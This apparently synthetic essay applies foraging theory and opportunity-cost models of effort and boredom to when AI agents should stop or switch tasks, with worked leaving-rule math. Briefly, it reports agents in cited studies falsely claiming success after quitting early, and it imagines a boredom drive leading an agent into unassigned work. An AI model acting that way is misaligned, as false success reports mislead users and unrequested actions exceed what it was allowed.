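# Opportunity-cost models of effort and boredom as guides to when AI agents should switch tasks

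## The choice between carrying on, switching and stopping

Opportunity-cost models of effort and boredom are psychological theories of why some activities feel hard or dull. According to these models, the feeling reflects what else a person could be doing with the same time or attention, and it nudges the person towards those alternatives. Ecologists study a related decision in foraging animals, which must choose when to leave one food source for the next. Developers of AI agents now face a similar decision, because agents can work for hours on tasks that may have no solution. It is unclear whether the older theories can help those developers.

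Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every result from a broken search tool irrelevant but kept searching until it had used all eight of its permitted actions. Suppose the user had three more questions waiting, all drawing on the same pool of actions. Each query to the broken tool would then leave one less action for questions the agent could have answered. Foraging researchers call this overstaying, which means remaining on a patch or task longer than the optimal rule prescribes.

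Agents also leave tasks too soon. In a document task from *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after finishing 11 of the 81 required pages, having used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was worse in this respect. In 83% of its measured failures at the longest workload, it met less than a quarter of its goals and left more than half of its allowance unused.

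If an agent quits at the first useless result, it loses every source that would have recovered a query or two later, but if it never quits, it uses up its whole budget on sources that never recover. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *BAGEN* by ending a run once the model declared the task impossible. This policy saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

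Whether carrying on too long or stopping too early does more damage depends on the agent and the task. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a small model reached its 100-step cap on 147 tasks, while a stronger system mostly finished well short of the cap and ended 64 of its 71 failures with a claim of success. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs timed out and 19% ended because the agent stopped. On AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks, by contrast, the agent itself ended 66% of all runs, at a median of 32% of the budget (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, *Long-Horizon Scaling*, 2026).

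How a run ended is weak evidence of which error occurred, though. A run that times out may have been stuck, or it may have been making steady progress and needed another hour. Zheng and colleagues got better evidence by comparing runs that stopped with runs of the same model on the same task that had nearly the same score and kept going. The runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, so at least some of the stops came too early.

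### Agents, harnesses and budgets

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use while it carries out a task. In practice, the model plans, acts through a tool such as a search engine or file editor, reads the result, adjusts, and repeats this loop until it finishes or needs human input.

The harness is the software around the model. It runs the model's tools, tracks its budget and can end its work. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many jobs for it, including deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic also uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model works under.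 The choice of harness can affect results, as some of the *SkillHorizon* tasks came out substantially differently when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted them in Codex, another harness.

In the loop that Anthropic describes for developers, the harness runs the model's tool calls and returns the results, and the agent carries on until the model writes a reply with no tool call. Nothing in this loop makes the model compare its task with any other. Without a limit, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

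A budget is a limit on what a run may consume. The sample configuration in Docker's *Budget* allows 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes, and the run stops when it exceeds any of these limits. Other budgets limit the number of actions or turns of the loop. Lin and colleagues distinguish the internal budget, mainly the tokens a model uses to reason, from the external budget, which covers the resources its actions commit in the world. In their simulated warehouse, the external budget consists of dollars, weeks and storage space.

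### Opportunity cost and sunk cost

The opportunity cost of an hour, a token or an action is the value of the best thing the agent could have done with it instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent in the earlier stuck search has ten actions left. Spending them on the stuck question gives a 10% chance of a right answer, and spending them on a waiting question gives a 60% chance. If a right answer is worth one point, staying has an expected return of 0.1 points and an opportunity cost of 0.6, so the agent should switch. If there are no waiting questions and unspent actions are worth nothing, the opportunity cost is zero and the 10% chance is worth taking.

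The stuck question is the same in both cases, so an agent that looks only at its current task cannot tell which case it is in. It needs some information about what else is available.

Saving tokens is usually worth something, because somebody pays for them. On the one software task in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. Stopping earlier would not necessarily have saved the difference, because nobody knows in advance which long runs will fail. In *CURA*, 15 of the 147 small-model runs that reached the cap still passed.

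The effort an agent has already put into a task is a sunk cost. It cannot be recovered, so by itself it should not affect the choice. An agent that has made thirty failed searches should decide the same way as one that has made three if their prospects from now on are the same. Their prospects often differ, however, because failures are evidence that an approach does not work, and because earlier effort may have produced something useful, such as a half-finished program.

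### Effort, boredom and fatigue

People seldom do this arithmetic, and rely partly on how the activity feels. In *When do we experience effort?*, Holton and Holton (2026) describe someone who has spent two fruitless hours on a laptop's software problem. Frustration builds, resisting it takes effort, and eventually the person slams the laptop shut. People also get bored, for example while doing schoolwork or waiting on a station platform. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* describes boredom as an unpleasant state that arises when people find their situation unsatisfying and want to do something more rewarding. Mental fatigue is a growing reluctance to continue demanding work after a long spell of it.

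Several psychologists think effort, fatigue and boredom help people choose between tasks. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, start from the premise that certain mental processes can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them on one task therefore means giving up their next-best use, and the feeling of effort is how a person experiences weighing the two. According to *Feeling the force*, the model distinguishes the tiredness that follows hours of mental work from the tiredness that follows a sleepless night, and treats the former as a motivational signal rather than the depletion of a finite mental resource. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, argue that boredom moves people to take up new goals when the old one no longer benefits them.

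Holton and Holton don't accept that effort measures a cost. They hold that it is the experience of resisting signals such as fatigue, boredom and frustration. But they too think these signals prompt us to do something, often to stop, and a designer of agents might want to borrow that function.

It makes sense that animals would have evolved promptings such as effort and boredom. A bird stripping berries from a bush finds fewer each minute, and staying leaves less time for the next bush, which also takes time to reach. Other things equal, birds that divided the day well would have raised more young. According to the marginal value theorem from foraging theory, under certain conditions an animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the average for the whole environment. An agent with several tasks and a finite supply of tokens has a similar problem, but it works for a user rather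 than for itself, and the user may care about one task far more than about the average.

### A rule, a signal or a drive

A designer could borrow three different things from this research, and they vary in how much of the animal comes with them.

A leaving rule is an explicit condition for ending work on a task, applied by the model or the harness. An example is "After five useless results in a row, stop searching and answer." Such a rule does not require anything like boredom, although a theory of boredom might help someone choose the condition.

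A boredom signal is a quantity that rises when a task yields little value or information, and it helps an agent decide whether to leave the task. For instance, a harness might show the model how long ago its score last improved, and the model could weigh that against signs that the next experiment is promising. The signal's usefulness depends largely on what it tracks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the most text a model can take in at once, a behavior some people call "context anxiety". A full context is a real constraint, but it is a poor guide to whether the task is still worth continuing, and the engineers responded by having the harness reset the context.

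A boredom drive is a boredom signal that the agent is motivated to reduce, so that the agent seeks other activity for its own sake. A developer might create one by applying a small penalty in training for every minute in which the agent learns nothing new. Human boredom seems to both inform and motivate, as a boredom drive would, whereas a boredom signal alone only informs. According to *The bright side of boredom*, people learn from boredom that what they are doing doesn't match their interests, and because boredom is unpleasant, it pushes them into something else.

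The difference between boredom as a signal and boredom as a drive shows when a dull task is still the best thing to do. Checking 81 pages for errors may yield little that is new after page ten. An agent with the signal can register this and continue to page 81, while an agent with the drive has a constant reason to leave the task.

### What the agent does after leaving

An agent sometimes gives up an approach but keeps the task. According to Anthropic, when a harness blocks a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent that leaves the task can stop and report to the user, move to another task the user has assigned, or choose a new task unprompted.

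Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent might stop, say that the charge is stuck, and ask whether to look up the expense policy. It might set the hotel charge aside and file the taxi fares, which are also part of the job. Or it might start something nobody asked for, such as auditing the whole department's hotel bills. An agent could do any of these after following the same rule for when to leave a task, and their risks are very different.

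Animals are less free to stop than software agents, which can end their run. A bird that leaves a bush still has to eat, and Bench and Lench argue that human boredom serves to get people pursuing new goals. If a designer copied boredom in full, the agent would look for something else to do in situations where a message to the user would have been enough.

That message has to be true, however. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found that failing coding agents often quit before the work is done and claim to have succeeded, after testing the code only against their own expectations. How often an agent stops also matters because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always pushes through risks misreading what the user intended. According to the company's figures, Claude checks in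 roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

### What would count as a useful principle

Few would dispute that an agent should leave a task when further work is no longer worthwhile, but the rule is hard to apply. A useful design principle has to specify when to leave in terms of things the model or the harness can observe. General advice to be more or less persistent is not enough. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models after training on shorter and longer stretches of work. Training on longer stretches made a model better at recovering from trouble but worse at some tasks it had already mastered with training on shorter stretches. On one text-editor task, its successes fell from five in eight attempts to three, while the average run grew from 13 episodes to 23. Eight attempts is a small sample, but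 successful runs also grew longer across the tasks as a whole.

The principle also has to beat a simple fixed limit, which takes one line of configuration. It should be compared with the best cap at the same average resource use, since almost any rule looks efficient beside an unlimited run. Caps leave room for improvement. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of perfect completions from 44.5% to 76.5%, but the higher limit also lets a hopeless run continue for twice as long. Zheng and colleagues set a separate time cap for each task using other models' records, but gained nothing over their tuned baselines. A rule that also considered the current run's progress gained between five and six points for the same agent time. A rule can therefore beat a fixed limit, at least on tasks that provide a score along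 the way.

Finally, the principle must not cause worse behaviour than it prevents. A penalty on long runs might lead an agent to announce success too soon. A drive to escape dull work might lead it to look for tasks that nobody assigned. Counting the tokens saved would not reveal either problem, so a designer would also have to check what the agent reported when it left a task and what it did next.

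## The marginal value theorem and the tasks it does not fit

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out how long an animal should stay in a patch of food that runs down as the animal eats. His marginal value theorem uses the gain curve, $g(t)$, which is the total expected value obtained from a task after time $t$, and the set-up time, $s$. For a bird, the set-up time is the flight to the next bush. For a software agent, it might be the time needed to install a codebase and read the documentation.

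Suppose all tasks are alike and the agent does one after another for a long time. Each round takes $t + s$ minutes and brings in $g(t)$, so the average rate is

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t + s}$$

The agent should choose the $t$ that makes this as large as possible. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{g'(t)\,(t+s) - g(t)}{(t+s)^2} = 0$$

Rearranging gives the theorem:

$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + s}$$

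The left side is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving. The right side is the background rate, the average value per minute across the whole environment, including time spent moving between tasks. The agent should leave when its rate of gain falls to the background rate. The background rate is the opportunity cost of staying, because another minute on the current task delays all later work by a minute, and a minute of later work yields the average value.

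As an example, take an agent that hunts for bugs in codebases with ten bugs each, with the gain curve $g(t) = 10(1 - e^{-t/10})$. It finds bugs at a rate of one a minute at first and about 0.37 a minute after ten minutes. Putting this curve into the theorem gives

$$e^{t^*/10} = 1 + \frac{t^* + s}{10}$$

With 5 minutes of set-up, the agent should leave after about 8.6 minutes, having found 5.8 bugs on average, at an overall rate of 0.42 bugs a minute. With 20 minutes of set-up, each switch takes more time, so the agent should stay for about 15.1 minutes and find 7.8 bugs, at an overall rate of 0.22 bugs a minute. According to Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, the biologist John McNamara argued that any model of a rate-maximizing forager would predict longer stays when travel takes longer, even if the models differ in their details.

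The number of bugs per codebase drops out of the equation. If every codebase held a hundred bugs instead of ten, the agent would find ten times as many but leave at the same moment, because the current rate and the background rate would both be ten times higher. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) derives the same equation for an animal that circulates among patches that refill between visits. If only one codebase is unusually rich, the agent should stay there longer. An agent used to ten bugs per codebase and a background rate of 0.42 bugs a minute should stay in a codebase with twenty bugs for about 15.5 minutes, until the rate there has also dropped to 0.42.

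The exact moment of leaving doesn't matter much here. With 5 minutes of set-up, leaving after 5 minutes lowers the overall rate by 7% and leaving after 15 minutes lowers it by 8%, but staying for half an hour lowers it by 36%.

### What the theorem takes for granted

In the standard version of the model, as Stephens sets it out, the forager already knows the gain curve of every type of patch and how often it will meet each type. It learns nothing useful while it forages. It meets patches one at a time, at random, and can't look for a new patch while it exploits the current one. Each gain curve starts at zero, rises, and eventually bends downwards. The forager tries to maximize its long-term average rate of net energy intake.

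Software agents break most of these assumptions at least some of the time. A harness can run several tasks in parallel, so the scarce resource may be tokens or money rather than time, though the same equations then apply with tokens in place of minutes. An agent given an unfamiliar codebase doesn't know its gain curve. Many agents also get only one task rather than a sequence of similar ones.

Maximizing a rate is also a questionable aim. In the example with 5 minutes of set-up, the agent leaves 4.2 of the ten bugs unfound. That is the right choice if the user has hundreds of similar codebases and wants as many bugs fixed as possible this week, but a user who is about to release this one would want the agent to stay. Stephens adds that an average does not reflect risk. He compares two options that each bring in 10 joules a minute on average, one with a standard deviation of 10 joules and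 the other with a standard deviation of 1,000. A forager that cares only about its long-term average should be indifferent between them, but real animals have preferences about such risks, as would a user with a deadline.

The theorem also depends on diminishing returns. If the gain curve is still getting steeper when the current rate equals the average, that moment is worse for leaving than any other nearby. An S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep, can therefore mislead an agent that watches only its current rate. A model's returns to extra reasoning may have that shape.

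### Tasks that pay at the end

The most extreme version of this problem is a task that yields nothing until it is finished. Suppose a data migration takes 20 minutes, including set-up, and is worth 10 points only if the agent finishes it. The background rate is 0.3 points a minute. During those 20 minutes the current rate of gain is zero, so an agent that followed the theorem's leaving condition would quit at once. But the agent should stay, because finishing the migration brings in 10 points in 20 minutes, or 0.5 a minute, which is more than the background rate.

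McNamara gave a rule that covers such cases in *Optimal patch use in a stochastic environment* (1982). It considers every plan the agent could follow from now on for deciding when to stop. For each plan $S$, let $G_S$ be the value the agent would still obtain from the task and $T_S$ the time it would still spend there. With $R$ as the background rate, the agent calculates

$$H = \max_S \left( E[G_S] - R \cdot E[T_S] \right)$$

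and stays as long as $H$ is positive. The second term charges the agent for its time at the background rate. If it finishes the migration, it gains 10 points and pays $0.3 \times 20 = 6$, so $H$ is 4. The time needed to set up the next task requires no separate charge, because the background rate already includes it.

Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, writes the rule in an equivalent form, as a ratio. The agent stays if, under some plan, expected gain divided by expected time exceeds the background rate. The highest such ratio over all possible stopping times is the best attainable rate, which is the highest average rate the task can still yield from now on. When returns diminish steadily, no future stretch of work can average more than the current rate, so the best attainable rate equals the current rate and McNamara's rule reduces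 to Charnov's. When the payoff comes late, only the best attainable rate gives the right answer. Green names three published models, the latest from 1997, that confuse the two rates by having the forager leave once its expected current rate falls to a critical value, and he calls this a mistake.

If the background rate is 0.6 rather than 0.3, the agent shouldn't start the migration. The best attainable rate at minute zero is still 0.5, and the job would earn 10 points but use time worth 12. If the agent is already at minute 10, it should stay, because it can earn the 10 points in 10 more minutes, which raises the best attainable rate to 1 point a minute. Staying and leaving are equally good at three minutes and twenty seconds, when the remaining time is worth exactly 10 points, and staying is better after that.

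An agent could easily be ten minutes into a task that it shouldn't have started. Better work may have arrived since it began, or the agent may have taken over the migration from another agent.

The choice to stay at minute 10 depends only on the remaining time and the remaining payoff, so it is not a sunk-cost error. An agent that inherited the half-finished migration, and had spent no time on it, should also stay. If the machine crashed at minute 10 and destroyed all the work, the task would again need 20 minutes, and both agents should leave. Staying after the crash to avoid wasting the first ten minutes would be a sunk-cost error.

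In practice, an agent's prospects are rarely so clear. An agent that thinks it is ten minutes from finishing may have thought so for an hour, and if the rule keeps relying on that overly optimistic estimate, the agent will stay on the task too long.

### Tasks that may have no solution

The agent often doesn't know whether a task is solvable. Suppose that half the tasks of some kind are solvable and that each attempt at a solvable one has an independent 20% chance of success. A success is worth 1, and the background rate is 0.05 per attempt.

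A run of failures is evidence that the task is unsolvable. A solvable task produces $n$ failures in a row with probability $0.8^n$, while an unsolvable task always does. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence, the chance that the task is solvable after $n$ failures is

$$q_n = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^n}{0.5 \times 0.8^n + 0.5}$$

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is $0.2 \times q_n$.

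| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |

After four failures, the next attempt is worth 0.058, more than the 0.05 available elsewhere. After five, it is worth 0.049, so the agent should leave after the fifth failure. The agent only needs to look one attempt ahead, because every failure lowers the chance of success, so a longer plan can't have a better average than the next attempt alone.

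When the agent leaves, the task still has a one in four chance of being solvable. Over many such tasks, the agent will abandon about a third of the solvable ones. This is the right policy under these assumptions, because the extra attempts needed to solve those tasks would earn more elsewhere. The fact that someone else later solved an abandoned task therefore does not by itself show that the agent quit too early.

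When the agent should leave depends heavily on the background rate and the share of tasks that are solvable. If the background rate is 0.02 per attempt instead of 0.05, the agent should leave after ten failures. If 90% of tasks are solvable and the background rate is still 0.05, it should leave after fifteen. A rule such as "give up after five failures" therefore can't be right for all tasks, and an agent with good reason to think its task is solvable should keep trying for much longer.

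The attempts also have to be independent. If an agent runs the same faulty command five times, the last four failures tell it very little about whether a different command would work. If a server is down, the chance of success may rise with time rather than fall, because the server may come back.

Looking only one step ahead fails when the first steps reveal how good a task is. Allan Oaten introduced a model of such cases in *Optimal foraging in patches* (1977). His forager knows how patches vary in general, but has to search a patch to find out what it contains. It may leave because it has learned that the patch was poor from the start, which Stephens describes as a second reason to leave, besides the decline of the patch in Charnov's model.

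Green applies Oaten's model to Lima's experiment on downy woodpeckers, published in 1984. The patches were wooden dowels with 24 holes each. In one version, 60% of the dowels were empty and each of the rest had seeds in exactly 12 holes. Green assumes that moving to another dowel takes as long as searching four holes. The best possible rate is then about 0.30 seeds per unit of time.

The first hole of a new dowel has only a 20% chance of containing a seed, so a bird that compared its current rate with the background rate would never start searching. After two empty holes, the chance for the third falls to 7.5%. But the third hole is still worth searching, because a seed there would show that the dowel is one of the good ones, with eleven more seeds in the remaining 21 holes. If the bird searches the third hole and continues to the end only if it finds a seed, it can expect 0.9 seeds in about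 2.6 units of time, or 0.35 per unit. After three empty holes, the same calculation gives 0.26, so the bird should leave.

This rule (leave after three empty holes, otherwise search the whole dowel) achieves almost 98% of the best possible rate. A bird that searched every dowel completely would achieve only about 56%. The real birds varied in how many empty holes they tolerated and still achieved more than 94%. An agent can use the same reasoning when it opens an unfamiliar codebase. A first test that is unlikely to find a bug may still be worth running if a failure would show that the code has many bugs.

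Finds don't have to come at fixed steps. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, consider an animal that finds food at random moments, at a rate $\lambda_H$ in rich patches and $\lambda_L$ in poor ones. If finds don't deplete the patch, then after $K$ finds in time $t$ the logarithm of the odds that the patch is rich is

$$y(t) = K \log\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_L} - (\lambda_H - \lambda_L)\,t + \log\frac{p_H}{p_L}$$

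where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of rich and poor patches. Each find raises the odds, and every minute without a find lowers them. Suppose an agent finds 0.4 bugs a minute in badly written code and 0.1 in well-written code. Each bug then multiplies the odds that the code is badly written by four, and about 4.6 minutes without a bug cancel that out.

If finds do deplete the patch, each one is evidence that the patch was rich but also leaves less to be found. Kilpatrick and colleagues show that even an ideal forager, when very unsure of its patch's quality, tends to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too soon. Some of the overstaying seen in animals and people may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than bad judgment.

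### Choosing a leaving rule

Stephens points out that the marginal value theorem is a mathematical condition that holds at the moment of leaving. It doesn't give an animal a way to recognize that moment. An animal can't measure its current rate of gain directly, because food comes in lumps. Green (1989) explains in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* that the true record of food gained during a visit is a staircase whose slope is zero almost all the time. A record of software bugs found during a search has the same shape.

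A forager therefore needs a rule based on things it can observe. Green describes three candidates: leave after a fixed number of finds, after a fixed time, or after a fixed time without a find (the giving-up time). According to work by Iwasa and colleagues that Green discusses, the best one depends on how the food is distributed. If every patch contains the same number of items, the forager should leave after a fixed number of finds. If items are scattered over the patches at random, the number already found gives no information about how many remain, so a fixed time is best. If some patches are much richer than others, the giving-up time is the best of the three, though a more complicated rule can do better.

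The second of these results is a point in favour of the fixed caps that many harnesses use. A time limit is a good rule when an agent's progress so far is a poor guide to what is left. But when tasks vary a lot in quality, ignoring progress greatly reduces the return. In one case that Green worked out, with very uneven patches, a forager that ignored its experience and searched every patch completely got 43% less than the optimum.

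Kilpatrick and El Hady modeled an environment in which half the patches are richer than average by some percentage and half are poorer by the same percentage. They compared each rule with an ideal forager that knows the type of each patch on arrival. Counting achieved 99.9% of the ideal when all patches were the same, but this fell to 27% as the patches became more different. The giving-up time stayed near 89% throughout, and it did better than counting once the rich and poor patches were each about 24% away from the average.

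They also calculated the best rule for a forager that responds only to the number of finds so far and the time since the last one. When there were two types of patch, the forager should give up quickly at first, then wait about ten times as long between finds once it has found more than a poor patch can hold. This rule achieved 95.3% of the ideal. A harness could apply a similar rule without a model of the environment, though somebody has to know what a poor patch holds to set it. In a bug hunt, for instance, the harness might allow five minutes without a find at first, but much longer once the agent has found more bugs than a good codebase ever contains.

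### Learning the background rate

All these rules need a background rate, which an agent in a new environment has to estimate. The simplest estimate is the total value obtained so far divided by the total time spent, including set-up. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) links decisions within a patch to a moving average of the forager's intake. This average gives recent experience more weight, so the estimate can follow a changing environment.

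In the bug-hunting example, this kind of learning works quickly. Suppose set-up takes 5 minutes and the agent starts with an estimate of 0.2 bugs a minute, less than half the true optimum of 0.42. It will stay in each codebase until its current rate falls to 0.2, which takes about 16 minutes, and will average 0.38 bugs a minute overall. If it then adopts 0.38 as its new estimate, it will leave after 9.7 minutes and average 0.422. One more round brings the average to 0.424, which is the optimum to three decimal places. Green's method for calculating optimal strategies uses the same idea. He guesses a background rate, finds the best strategy for that guess, and looks for the guess that equals the rate its strategy produces.

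An agent stays too long if its estimate is too low and leaves too early if its estimate is too high. The two errors can cause unequal losses. In this example, an agent whose estimate is half the true value loses 9% of the best possible rate, while an agent whose estimate is double the true value loses 46%, because it spends most of its time on set-up.

Real environments are harder to learn than this one, because tasks differ and each is uncertain. *Adaptive Value of Learning* (2009) notes that most studies had treated uncertainty about the patch separately from uncertainty about the habitat, although the two are linked. A forager that finds little can't tell straight away whether it is in a poor patch of a rich habitat and should leave, or in a typical patch of a poor habitat and should be more patient.

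Kilpatrick and El Hady's July 2026 analysis deals with both at once. Their forager has to learn how fast rich and poor patches yield food and what share of patches are rich. It learns the yields fairly quickly, because the gaps between finds lengthen as it eats, and it can infer from this how much food the patch held at the start. In the richer environments they studied, depletion made this learning up to about three times as fast.

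The share of rich patches takes much longer to learn, because each patch provides only one observation, however long the forager stays. If a share $p$ of patches are rich and the forager can always tell which type it has visited, the expected squared error of its estimate after $n$ visits is about $p(1-p)/n$. With 40% rich patches, the typical error is about 15 percentage points after ten visits and still about 8 points after forty. The error is larger if the forager sometimes mistakes one type for the other. An agent that sees only a few tasks in a run therefore can't learn much about the share of rich tasks from that run alone. A harness that keeps records across many runs could supply this information.

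Precise estimates matter less than one might expect. In one comparison, Kilpatrick and El Hady gave foragers different initial assumptions. After a single patch, the foragers' errors in estimated yield differed by a factor of 21, but their long-run intake differed by at most 4.4%. The foragers corrected their assumptions after a few finds, and intake varies fairly little near the optimum anyway.

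Errors about how quickly a patch runs down can be much more serious. The forager with a model of its environment did better than any simple giving-up time as long as its belief about depletion was between 22% below the true value and 47% above it. When it overestimated depletion by more than that, it left too early and its intake declined gradually. Underestimating was more dangerous, because the forager expected the patch to hold more food than it did and planned to leave only after a certain number of finds. If the patch held fewer items than that, the forager never left. An agent that is too optimistic about how many bugs remain could get stuck in the same way. Kilpatrick and El Hady caution that the sudden collapse in intake depends on their assumption that a patch eventually yields nothing. The risk is still a reason to keep a hard cap in the harness as a backstop, whatever rule the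 agent follows.

They also tested what happens when the forager treats its best guess as certain. Doing this for the rate of depletion, which was the same in every patch, reduced intake by only 0.3 percentage points. Also doing it for the current patch's type reduced intake by another 8.8 points. This suggests that an agent should keep and update an explicit probability that its current task is solvable, instead of deciding early whether it is.

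Foragers that had to find a good leaving rule by trial and error, from rewards alone, reached 74% to 80% of the ideal, compared with 95% to 96% for those that learned about the environment. A rule tuned in advance can do almost as well as the second group, but it may stop working when conditions change. When Kilpatrick and El Hady changed the travel time and kept the old thresholds, foragers using the simple rules lost more than a tenth of the attainable intake. A cap tuned on tasks with a short set-up could likewise perform poorly if a developer later used it for tasks with a long one.

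A forager that wants to learn about its environment leaves patches at different times from one that wants to eat as much as possible, and sometimes later. When all patches were alike but their yield was unknown, the information-seeking forager stayed much longer. In one setting with easy travel, it left after about 31 units of time, while the reward-seeking forager left after 3.5. When the yields were known but the share of rich patches was not, the information-seeking forager left rich patches early to sample others. A boredom signal that rises when a task stops being informative could therefore make an agent leave too late or too soon, depending on what the agent is uncertain about.

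### When there is only one task

Many agents get a single assignment and shut down when it ends, so there is no sequence of tasks to average over and the background rate is undefined. Past earnings can't replace that rate, because they don't show what the agent could earn by leaving now. An agent may have earned 0.4 points a minute on last week's tasks, but if no such task is waiting, it gains nothing by leaving early.

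If the background rate is set to zero because the agent has nothing else to do, the theorem implies that the agent should never give up on the earlier example of a task that may be unsolvable, since the chance that the next attempt succeeds never quite reaches zero. Few users would want that, because they pay for the tokens and may be waiting for an answer. The opportunity cost falls on the user, and the agent can't discover it by looking at its own tasks.

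Somebody therefore has to state a cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, do this for a language model that answers the same prompt repeatedly while a second model scores each answer. They treat each answer as a box that costs a fixed amount to open and contains an unknown reward, and the user keeps the best one. If the distribution of scores is known, the optimal policy is to continue until the best score so far reaches a threshold $\tau$, defined by

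$$E[\max(v - \tau,\, 0)] = c$$

where $v$ is the score of a new answer and $c$ is the cost of generating it. At the threshold, the expected improvement from one more answer exactly pays for that answer.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each attempt carries a penalty of 0.005 on the same scale, the threshold is 0.9 and the model needs ten attempts on average. If the penalty is 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.8 and the average drops to five. With no penalty, the threshold would be 1 and the model would never stop.

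Nobody knows the distribution of scores beforehand, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold from the answers as they come in. The estimate is deliberately optimistic, so that a few bad early answers don't make the model stop too soon. On two datasets, their method matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers and choosing the best, while generating 15% to 35% fewer answers on average. This is good evidence that a leaving rule can work without any rival task. But the setting is easy because every attempt gets a score, attempts are independent, and the model can always return its best answer so far.

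The same approach works for the task that may be unsolvable. If an attempt costs 50 cents and a solution is worth 10 dollars to the user, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 5%. This is the same threshold as before, and the agent should again stop after five failures. If the solution is worth 25 dollars, the threshold is 2% and the agent should stop after ten. If several tasks share a limited budget, the agent can replace the 50 cents with the budget's shadow price, which is the value that one more unit of budget would add.

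## Theories of effort and boredom as signals of opportunity cost

A rule for when an agent should leave a task needs a value for the agent's time. When the agent has no other tasks, a developer has to set that value. Nobody sets it for a person marking exam papers or struggling with a crossword, but several psychologists think that feelings signal it, at least roughly, by making a task seem harder or duller as the alternatives become more attractive.

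### The model of Kurzban and colleagues

The scarce processes in the 2013 model are the executive functions, which people use to hold numbers in mind, switch between rules or suppress a habit. Using them for one task has an opportunity cost because a person could apply them to almost any other task instead. Visual processes also do a great deal of work, but people can't redirect them to other tasks, such as planning a holiday. The model therefore correctly predicts that seeing doesn't feel effortful.

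The next step is to value the best alternative use of attention. *Feeling the force* explains that daydreaming is nearly always a candidate because people can start at any moment and enjoy it at once. Attention can also be divided, so an easy task leaves some of it free for daydreaming, while a demanding task leaves very little.

In an invented example, daydreaming with full attention is worth 5 points a minute to someone, and proportionally less with partial attention. A sorting task earns 4 points a minute and takes up 30% of the person's attention, so the person loses 1.5 points of daydreaming. An arithmetic task also earns 4 points but takes up 90%, so the person loses 4.5 points. Only the sorting is worth doing. If the arithmetic earned 6 points, it would be worth doing too, though the person would still give up three times as much daydreaming as for the sorting.

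People are aware only of the effort that results from these numbers. That feeling pushes them to move executive functions off the current task. Pay, deadlines and promises also affect whether they switch, but other things being equal, a person who feels this effort concentrates less and performs worse.

The feeling of effort should also grow during a long session with a fixed reward. A volunteer who will receive 20 dollars regardless gains less and less from each extra minute of concentration, while daydreaming remains as pleasant as before. More generally, Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, point out that if effort reflects opportunity cost, it should depend on a person's expectations and surroundings as well as on the task, regardless of what limits executive functions.

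### Willpower as a resource that runs out

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and for years this was the leading explanation of mental fatigue. Psychologists call the loss of self-control that follows from using up this resource ego depletion. In a typical experiment, half the participants do a task that demands self-control and half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

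If a tired person's performance dropped because the task was no longer worth the attention, as the opportunity-cost model holds, more money should restore it. If it dropped because a resource had run out, as the resource theory holds, more money shouldn't help unless the person had been holding some of that resource back.

A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 published tests put the depletion effect at 0.62 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Carter and McCullough argued in *Is ego depletion too incredible?*, a commentary on Kurzban and colleagues, that this figure was far too high because researchers tend not to publish failures. The experiments were so small that, even if the true effect were 0.62, each would have had only about a 55% chance of a statistically significant result. About 109 of the 198 should therefore have succeeded, but 151 did. The probability of so many successes by chance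 was below one in a billion.

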